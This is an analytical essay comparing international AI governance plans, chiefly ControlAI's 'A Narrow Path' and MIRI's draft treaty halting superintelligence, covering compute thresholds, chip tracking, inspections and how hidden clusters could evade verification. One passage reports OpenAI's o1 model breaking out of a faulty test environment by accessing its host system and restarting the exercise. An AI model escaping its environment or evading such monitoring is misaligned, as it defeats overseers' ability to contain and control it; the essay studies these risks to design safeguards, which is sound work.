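If China's leaders expected to lose the race anyway, they might prefer a small share of an enormous sum to nothing. The promise about sovereignty is more valuable but less reliable, because China would have no obvious way to enforce it against a coalition with superintelligence. The penalty for refusing is also weaker than it looks, since the United States already restricts chip exports to China. Anthropic judges that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence and that a shortage of compute holds them back. Yet China had about 231,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues. If one developer could use them all at half capacity, it would pass 10²⁷ FLOP in just over three months.

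The race to AGI might continue, with one Western competitor instead of several. The 2024 Forethought note predicts that centralisation would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal models. It adds that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. MacAskill replies that a pause of even a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable. MIRI's researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. With that lead, the project could pause for up to six months in total before it had to resume or let a rival pass it.

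The project could use that time to seek a wider agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a division to track adversaries' progress and plan for crises, and a separate team to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but they expect a small group of allies to negotiate faster and share sensitive technology more easily. Whether to leave China out therefore depends on whether it seems more likely that the project would never start because Washington will not share control with Beijing, or that it would start but be unable to risk slowing down.

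### Middle-sized countries on their own

Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, leaves out both the United States and China. It is for "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also says that no middle power can match the United States or China by itself. According to the blueprint, bridge powers can either rely on foreign AI, whose suppliers may cut them off, or limit their use of it and fall behind. Seven months after the blueprint was published, the Mythos episode showed that the risk of being cut off was real.

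The partnership would pool its members' computing power and researchers. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave American employers. Members would share the cost of preparing data, run a few core facilities and aim for better algorithms and more reliable systems rather than try to match American spending.

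Whether the coalition could keep up depends on how much frontier AI will cost. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion. Extending their growth rate to 2030 gives about $38 billion, but MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If he is right, pooling resources would not be enough. The blueprint also assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, so Washington could slow the partnership by restricting exports.

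Even a successful partnership would not secure an exit by itself. It would have no power to inspect, license or forbid anyone else's work, and the blueprint does not claim that it would have a monopoly. Even if it built the safest models in the world, American and Chinese developers could carry on as before, and might even speed up in response to a new competitor. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful, which is reasonable if the aim is sovereignty and influence. They hope it would give its members more weight in negotiations and, because developers compete for researchers, encourage responsible development elsewhere.

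That weight could help start MacAskill's project, in which a group of democracies organises first and then bargains with the United States. One threat on MacAskill's list is an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European joint venture that ended Boeing's dominance of the airliner market. There are signs that such countries can act together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A shared laboratory would cost them far more than a joint statement. If the laboratory did win them a place in MacAskill's coalition, they would have to stop using it for the independent frontier training it was built to do.

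## A Narrow Path

MacAskill's coalition would build superintelligence itself, whereas ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded, wants governments to stop everyone from building it. In October 2024 the group published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan with Miotti as lead author. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up regulators that should prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they create international institutions so that these controls do not collapse under rivalry between states or secret development by smaller groups. Phase 2 is the development of "transformative AI under human control", meaning AI that could change science and the economy but could not overpower people.

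The order matters because the 20-year halt begins with national laws, and the international body is there to make it last. Miotti explained the plan that autumn in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, and estimated that superintelligence was three to 15 years away. Setting up a new treaty organisation might take much of that time, while a parliament can pass a law within months.

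Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function". It makes planners check whether their measures together would hold back superintelligence for that long, not just whether each would help a little. The figure also allows for how slowly governments build institutions and scientists build new fields. It is not a forecast of when somebody will solve alignment, so the reason for the ban might be just as strong in year 21.

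### What Phase 0 would forbid

David Wood's dw2 blog post *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024) lists the main measures. Countries would prohibit AI that can escape from its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers would need a valid safety justification before deploying a system, and separate licences for training, compute and applications. Regulators would monitor and enforce these rules.

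The two prohibitions protect every other limit on an AI system, because a limit is useless if the system can leave the computer that imposes it or build a successor without that limit. OpenAI reported a mild case of escape in September 2024. Testers had given its o1 model a hacking exercise that turned out to be faulty. The model gained access to the system hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that instead. Miotti points out that the model crossed one barrier but never left the server. Under Phase 0, a developer that found an ability to escape would have to remove it, contain it or give up the model.

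The ban on AI improving AI applies to "found systems", ControlAI's term for programs that a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, rather than ones that people write. Under the ban, OpenAI could not have used GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5, but its staff could still use AI to transcribe their meetings, and Nvidia could use it to design chips. Courts would settle the cases in between.

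When ControlAI posted a summary of *A Narrow Path* online, one reader objected that this ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that its definition covers only a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. The response to this was that the definition still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. That seems right, and the ban would now mean giving up more, because OpenAI expects that AI may soon do a significant share of its research. For the same reason, a ban that exempted such work would achieve much less.

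The safety justification has to show in advance what a system cannot do. Engineers calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before they build it, and Miotti wants AI developers to do something similar. This is fairly easy for a program that only reads cancer scans or predicts protein structures. The developer of a general model would have to rule out only dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and could choose the method. One way might be to show that the training data contained no chemistry.

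Most of today's general models would struggle to pass this test, since their developers keep discovering new abilities after release. Miotti says the plan is not about shutting down all AI development, and he expects most labour to be automated at current rates even without superintelligence. But a regulator that applied the test strictly might have to withdraw products that millions of people already use.

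### Licences and data centres

Much of the licensing depends on compute thresholds, but Miotti accepts that these miss gains from better algorithms and from letting a finished model work longer on each answer. The plan therefore also has regulators treat an AI system as though it had crossed a compute threshold if it outperforms human remote workers on the same tasks. Miotti reasons that an AI as competent as a person could also do AI research, and much faster.

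This trigger would catch a breakthrough that a limit on chips would miss, but it seems to conflict with the prediction that most labour will still be automated. Either specialised systems would have to do nearly all of that work, or regulators would have to license many general systems that had crossed the threshold.

The plan also caps the computing power of each data centre, so that governments can calculate a "breakout time", the time a cheater would need to train a forbidden model. If the cap were 1,000 H100s, a data centre running them at half capacity would need more than six years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the owner smuggled in another 9,000 chips, the run would still take nearly eight months, during which inspectors might notice. Better algorithms would shorten the breakout time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after two years the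 original 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in under nine months. Miotti describes the real cap as "pretty high", which would shorten the breakout time further unless the forbidden models were also much larger.

A developer could also split a training run between many sites. Miotti replies that this is inefficient, because chips in different places exchange data slowly, and that monitoring and sanctions would deal with any remaining attempts. In future, chips might check whether a run has a valid licence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is among those working on such mechanisms, but Miotti does not want governments to wait for them.

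Under A Narrow Path, national regulators could shut down a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. In an emergency, though, a cloud provider or developer would switch off a dangerous model, rather than the regulator. A reader of the summary worried that a company might hesitate because the shutdown would cost it money. The reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. Chips with built-in controls might eventually make this arrangement possible.

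### If only some countries act

Phase 0 is supposed to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. This requires every country capable of building it to adopt the measures, and Miotti speaks of putting them in place in "all major AI players". MIRI estimates that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months, and one shared only with China a couple of years. After that, countries that had not passed the laws could still develop superintelligence.

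If only some countries adopted the Phase 0 limits, they would be tempted to repeal them. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti imagines a government that has limited its own companies, sees others rushing ahead and asks why it should continue. A partial Phase 0 might therefore delay superintelligence by a few years at most, and the countries that had given up the most would be the most likely to repeal their limits.

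A small group of countries could do better if it controlled the supply of chips, which depends on TSMC, Nvidia and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. If those companies' governments adopted Phase 0 and refused to supply anyone who had not, other countries would have only the chips they already had or could make themselves. But China already has enough chips for very large training runs, so export controls would slow it but not stop it.

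### The commission and the laboratory

Phase 1 is meant to remove the temptation to defect. Its main body, the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the IAEA and would monitor stocks of AI chips, check that each country licenses its developers and enforces the prohibitions, and help countries monitor one another. National regulators would keep the power to stop a training run, and the main penalty for a country that refused to comply would be sanctions from the others. The commission would therefore depend on governments to act on what it found.

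Miotti thinks this can work because similar arrangements have worked before. He says the IAEA functions "pretty well", few countries have used biological weapons since the treaty banning them, and many governments quickly prohibited human cloning despite its possible economic value. These precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, which has no inspectorate. Few governments have believed that cloning would decide who dominated the world. Restrictions on cloning also come mostly from national rules, so they are better evidence for Phase 0 than for Phase 1.

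Miotti also argues that the alternatives are worse. If countries cannot agree to prevent superintelligence, one of them may try to force the rest, and forcing a nuclear power could mean nuclear war. Governments should therefore try cooperation first. The risk of war is a good reason to negotiate, but it also limits enforcement, because if sanctions failed against a nuclear power, the commission's members would face the risk of war that the plan is designed to avoid.

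Critics worry that such an authority would need oppressive surveillance. Miotti replies that delay would make this worse. As long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, governments can control it by monitoring them, but once anyone can run it at home, governments would have to monitor everyone. For this reason, the plan would also restrict the release of the most powerful models' weights, which anyone could then copy.

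The second institution is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory derived from MAGIC. Under tight security, it would do more advanced research than private companies could, and would share the benefits with member countries once it had shown them to be safe. It would give governments an alternative to racing to develop AI on their own.

The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether this offer would persuade a country such as Nigeria, which might expect faster growth outside the agreement. Docker also pointed out that a discovery useful for medicine might be useful for weapons. Miotti agreed that even controllable AI could help someone design a new pathogen, and suggested that GUARD might release some results only to member governments or through other restricted channels. That is sensible, but it weakens the offer, because Nigeria would immediately give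 up some freedom to develop AI in return for benefits that GUARD might later judge too dangerous to share.

### Who decides that AI is safe

Phase 2 is meant to establish how much intelligence people can safely build. Developers already use scaling laws, which predict that a model trained with more compute will be better overall. These laws do not predict at what point it will be able to program as well as a professional or manipulate people. Miotti compares the situation to the study of heat before thermometers, when an experimenter might put one hand in hot water and the other in cold and note the difference.

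Researchers would start by testing AI systems and people on the same real jobs, because existing benchmarks mostly compare one AI system with another. They would then try to build a theory of intelligence from the results. If the theory worked, they could estimate where superintelligence begins and stop short of it by a safety margin, much as engineers build bridges to hold more than the expected traffic.

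GUARD would do the riskiest work, and companies could build less dangerous systems under licence. Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide whether a company's model has escaped its environment, so that the company does not judge itself. An international laboratory needs an outside judge as much as a company does, but when Docker asked about GUARD, Miotti said that only research "proven safe" could leave the laboratory and did not say who would check the proof.

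Phase 2 does not end the need for a ban. Even if GUARD built excellent AI below the line, someone else could cross it, so the exit depends on lasting prevention. Wood suggests a more flexible arrangement in which countries would begin with specific restrictions like those in Phase 0. If the science of intelligence went well, they might let a single organisation build superintelligence, and if it went badly, they would stop all major improvements to AI. Wood expects that specialised AI could help inspectors keep up with developers, which would let the initial pause last longer than sceptics think.

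### Whether China's regulators would enforce it

In 2025 ControlAI and the research group Apart Research invited outsiders to find weaknesses in the plan. One entry examined how Phase 0 might work in China. The plan assumes that national regulators will be independent of politics, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from local governments and industry. A regulator might first overlook an incomplete report or a doctored test, and end up protecting a company that was close to superintelligence. This could happen while the treaty was still in force and without Beijing having decided to break it.

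The entry's examples from several industries include China's attempt in the early 2000s to regulate electricity independently, which political and commercial interests hindered. During a campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspectors. AI companies and data centres also bring investment and prestige to a region, so local officials might protect them too.

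Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* relies partly on companies to police themselves, but internal oversight can fail. At the retailer Pinduoduo, it was too weak to stop the company from producing apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors. Similarly, an AI developer might train several models below the compute threshold and combine them into a more capable one, while its own review board certified each run as legal.

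The example from finance is the technology company Ant Group. Chinese regulators halted its record share sale in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start. The entry cites the case as evidence that these regulators are not independent, but the case also shows that they can stop a powerful company very quickly when the leadership wants them to. China's political system may therefore be less of an obstacle to starting Phase 0 than to continuing it after the leadership's priorities change.

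The entry accepts that independence is unrealistic in China and recommends competence and outside verification instead. It uses China's civil nuclear industry as a model, because IAEA inspectors work there alongside national agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. For AI, this would mean international inspectors who could check data centres directly instead of depending on reports from local officials. The commission could do this, but it is not created until Phase 1, after countries are supposed to have begun enforcing the bans.

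China's reasons for complying might also weaken over time. The threat of a trade ban gives it some reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but will matter less as it learns to make its own. The entry therefore recommends offering rewards from the start, such as a leading role in GUARD. It adds that the United States and its AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China, because they already have most of the chips and so have even less to fear from a trade ban.

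Another entry in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, by Giftson T, also found that states had too few incentives to sign, that the definitions were vague, and that the licensing system was unfair. It proposed oversight starting when chips are manufactured, and a moratorium on general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it. It concluded that even these changes could not guarantee the full 20 years.

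### From a plan to a campaign

By 2026 ControlAI was asking governments for something much simpler, an international ban on superintelligence. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The statement's supporters include members of Parliament, senators and the Bloc Québécois. The German version, which the politician Matthias David Mieves supports, closely followed the Canadian text and also called on Canada, rather than Germany, to negotiate.

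The statement that ControlAI now asks lawmakers to sign does not mention GUARD or any other joint laboratory, though the group may still favour one in the long run. Omitting the laboratory avoids the question of why it should be exempt from the ban, and lawmakers can support the statement without taking a view on licences or data-centre caps. But the omission also removes the main benefit that the 2024 plan offered to countries with little AI of their own. A country like Nigeria would now join mainly for its own safety, so its government would have to believe that the danger is real.

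ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. Support is strongest in Britain, where 125 parliamentarians had signed by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Most of this support came from meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from the public produced only five to ten signatures. The same analysis describes an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill as the first to put binding powers over catastrophic AI risk before Parliament.

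In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In a letter that ControlAI published, they also urged him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The government declined to back the bill.

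Later that month, US lawmakers including Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). These bills revive the idea behind Phase 0, that countries can begin with their own laws. The American bill matters more because it would apply to most of the leading companies. A British law would cover Google DeepMind's headquarters in London but not its parent company's data centres in the United States. Britain would therefore still need the agreement that Sobel's supporters want it to pursue at the G20.

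## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement that governments could use as a starting point for negotiating an international ban on superintelligence. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and historical precedents. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, which might be decades. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, condenses more than fifty pages into a few.

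The MIRI draft would begin with an agreement between the two governments whose companies lead the field, and they would then press all other governments to join. People could keep using existing AI models, but developers could not build more capable general ones. *A Narrow Path* would start with national laws and add an international body later. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the draft's main rival, would let development continue under international control.

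### Two governments and a technical body

The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, sets policy and adopts and funds the budget. It acts only by consensus, so each country has a veto. The Coalition Technical Body, which is under the Council, does the daily work of registering chips, coordinating inspections and updating the technical rules. The Council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, for four years and can dismiss them early. Either government can veto anything the technical body decides.

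The Director-General's one important independent power is to immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the rule also makes it harder to lower the limits, which will be necessary as algorithms improve. If the Director-General lowered a limit in an emergency, either government could restore the old one a month later by withholding its approval.

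Other countries would have little say. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council members agree on it, so the United States and China could change the rules without the other signatories' consent. The Council can admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect that countries with real leverage over AI might get a seat.

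Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but could hardly sign as a state alongside China. The draft's commentary suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### What developers could still train

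The agreement would bar developers from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and from using more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Developers would need no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to show the technical body their code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

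MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. If costs rise in proportion to compute, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $10,000, which many university departments can afford. The two governments would need many inspectors, and a Chinese official could reject an American university's experiment.

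The limit on post-training is meant for models that governments can no longer recall. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running a model they have already downloaded, but they might be able to stop them from substantially improving it.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could own a cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. This cap follows from the training limits. At 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. On either assumption, the owner of an unmonitored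 cluster could easily pass the point where monitoring should begin, but would need years to train a forbidden model.

These limits are far below current practice. MIRI's summary cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The upper limit is the same as MAGIC's. Grok-3 used about 460 times that much compute, and training it on 16 H100s would take about 1,840 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI hardware, four of which set a limit on training. The MIRI draft's limit is the lowest, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP the paper lists for A Narrow Path.

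MIRI argues for limits this low, even though much larger models have not caused a catastrophe, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. It compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake. MIRI also expects algorithms to improve before any agreement takes effect. It calls the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, is too little for superintelligence.

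### Why the draft also restricts research

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a given system falls threefold each year, or about a hundredfold every 4.2 years. If a dangerous system needed 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement began, it would need 10²⁴ FLOP about 4.2 years later, and a developer could train it within the upper limit. After another 4.2 years it would need only 10²² FLOP, and a developer could train it on 16 chips in about two weeks without anyone's permission.

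The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. At those rates, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take 13 to 20 months. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, all of roughly three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

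Even the slowest of these rates would make a compute limit ineffective if it had to last for decades. The faster rates matter more for how long governments can wait before they agree. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft appeared. After two years of threefold annual progress, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that had previously needed 9 × 10²⁴, which is still well below the frontier. After two years of sixtyfold annual progress, it would match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷, about eight times the size of Grok-3's. The sixtyfold estimate measures how fast developers catch up with abilities that somebody has already reached, so it may not apply so far beyond existing models. If it did, the draft's limit would no longer be cautious after those two years.

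Progress also comes in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size could make the limits unsafe with little warning, and a new kind of AI might hardly need specialised chips.

Article VIII restricts research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and methods for training one model across many small sites. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. A Research Controls division of the technical body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish.

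The article gives broad categories and leaves the exact boundary to this division. Some flexibility is necessary because nobody can list dangerous discoveries in advance, but researchers could face prison for violating a boundary that officials are free to change. Another difficulty, raised by Epoch AI, is that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. The draft lets inspectors restrict how data is selected and generated in monitored runs, but nobody would check the data in smaller runs.

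American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations to find out whether people are doing banned research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, only hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. A secret project that hired many of them would probably attract attention, but the draft's commentary concedes that a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might not.

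Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even at a private company. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to publish how a hydrogen bomb works. In the 1990s an international centre took a gentler approach by giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. AI researchers who lost their jobs under the agreement might need similar help.

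These powers would be useful to an authoritarian government, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which would be worse. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is still decades away, the controls on researchers would do harm before anyone could build it.

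### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and place it in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, but smaller clusters would have to move, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Appendix D has a slower timetable than the article. Authorities would begin with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, and would need two years to reach the smallest. The following table compares the timetable's targets with the time each cluster would need to train a model, assuming it uses 16-bit numbers and runs at half capacity.

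| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Target for registering larger clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 7.7 months | 64 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years | Year 2 |

Within its own borders, a government can require owners to report their chips, check chip makers' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and buy up loose chips. It is much harder to show a rival that every chip is accounted for. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips will not appear in honest sales records.

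Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification would fail first in the search for hidden chips. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from sales data that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips might be impossible to trace even to an owner.

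If a state actively hid its chips, MIRI's researchers could not rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a site with 10,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months. They warn that the evidence on satellite detection comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They agree with the pessimists that a limit as low as 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

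Failing to find a small cluster would not be a disaster at first. A thousand hidden chips could break the upper limit in 23 days, but they would need more than six years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They become more dangerous as algorithms improve, so the search for chips and the controls on research depend on each other. If the research controls work, inspectors can miss the small sites without serious danger.

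New chips are easier to control because few factories make them. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a registered facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally trade chips with one another but not with countries outside the agreement, which would give other countries a reason to join. The Council could also cap annual production so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave.

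Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, and repeat part of a declared job to see whether they got the same result. With current methods, chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

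The chips might eventually be able to monitor their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would at first need constant physical access. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Both governments might refuse to sign without that exception, but military sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

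### Inspections, disputes and force

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, by inspectors whom both it and the accusing country had approved.

The MIRI draft is weakest for the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Scher and colleagues model the inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop them.

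The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's own intelligence gathering. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns. Members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, and to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would still have its own intelligence, and would probably count the refusal as further evidence of a violation.

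A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Here too, the Council could not rule against either of its two members without that member's consent.

Article XII describes Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A member may take them on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, avoid harming civilians where it can, and stop once the threat is over. It may not use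 the action to annex territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

A state can act without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and an attacker that sits on the Council can veto a finding against itself. The grounds for action are also broad, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run that costs a little over a million dollars could therefore count as such an attempt, although any response would have to be proportionate.

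Scher and colleagues justify early action by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, so a country that had never signed the agreement would have good reason to dispute their reading. As precedents, they cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike either member of the Council, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Many treaties leave the threat of force implicit, but Scher and colleagues prefer to state it because they think a clear threat deters better and lets the agreement limit how states carry it out.

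A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. For the United States, this would mean giving up most of the world's AI computing power. It is hard to imagine a government complying. The commentary suggests stronger measures, such as letting the two governments install kill switches in each other's data centres, but the draft does not include them.

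### From a joint declaration to a halt

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Appendix C describes one possible route in six stages, which Scher and colleagues offer as an illustration rather than a recommendation.

In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, including launching a first cyberattack on power grids, hospitals or elections. The two countries also begin to track AI chips and research. In stage two, they set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs. In stage three, they negotiate binding limits and test the methods for checking chips.

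The halt begins in stage four. In stage five, the world works on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In stage six, it builds superintelligence safely.

The early steps would be useful even if nothing followed them, and arms control has often grown through steps like these. But the appendix gives no dates, and nobody has to stop training larger models until stage four. MIRI hopes a near miss or a change in public opinion would speed up the process. Without one, the governments might still be building trust when the first dangerous system appeared.

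### Whether the draft has an exit

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve. Experts would have to agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work. Strong controls would have to prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A cautious, globally monitored project would have to build the superintelligence. World leaders might add their own conditions, for example on unemployment.

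Critics who prefer Plan A object that the draft has no exit plan. It would delay superintelligence, but it would also hold back the more capable models they want to study and use as research assistants. They also doubt that the halt would last. Governments change over 30 years, and one might pull out. Similar agreements often broke down in war games that some of these critics ran. They would rather keep building the most capable AI that people can still control, and use it to make fast progress on safety.

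Defenders of the draft reply that its governing Council can change the rules, and so can allow a larger system when researchers can show it would be safe. The technical body can already grant safety evaluations exceptions to the limits, subject to the Council's veto. They argue that a detailed exit plan written today would be guesswork, and that people who know more should make the decision later.

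This answers the complaint that the halt could never end, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know when to end it. None of the four conditions appears in the fifteen articles. The two governments could lift the limits at any time if both wanted economic growth badly enough, or one could keep them in place for decades because it feared that the other would benefit more. If the conditions were written into the agreement, the two governments could still amend it, but they would have to explain publicly why they had changed their minds.

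The deeper disagreement is about whether AI can safely do alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early AGI systems may be unable to solve the hard problems in alignment, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. If they are right, keeping models weak loses little useful help with alignment. But the halt would delay the research that is supposed to end it if AI below the dangerous level could do much of that research.

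### Whether AI has already overtaken the draft

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before anyone built AI that could automate AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence very much. That judgement is much harder to defend in December 2026, when AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

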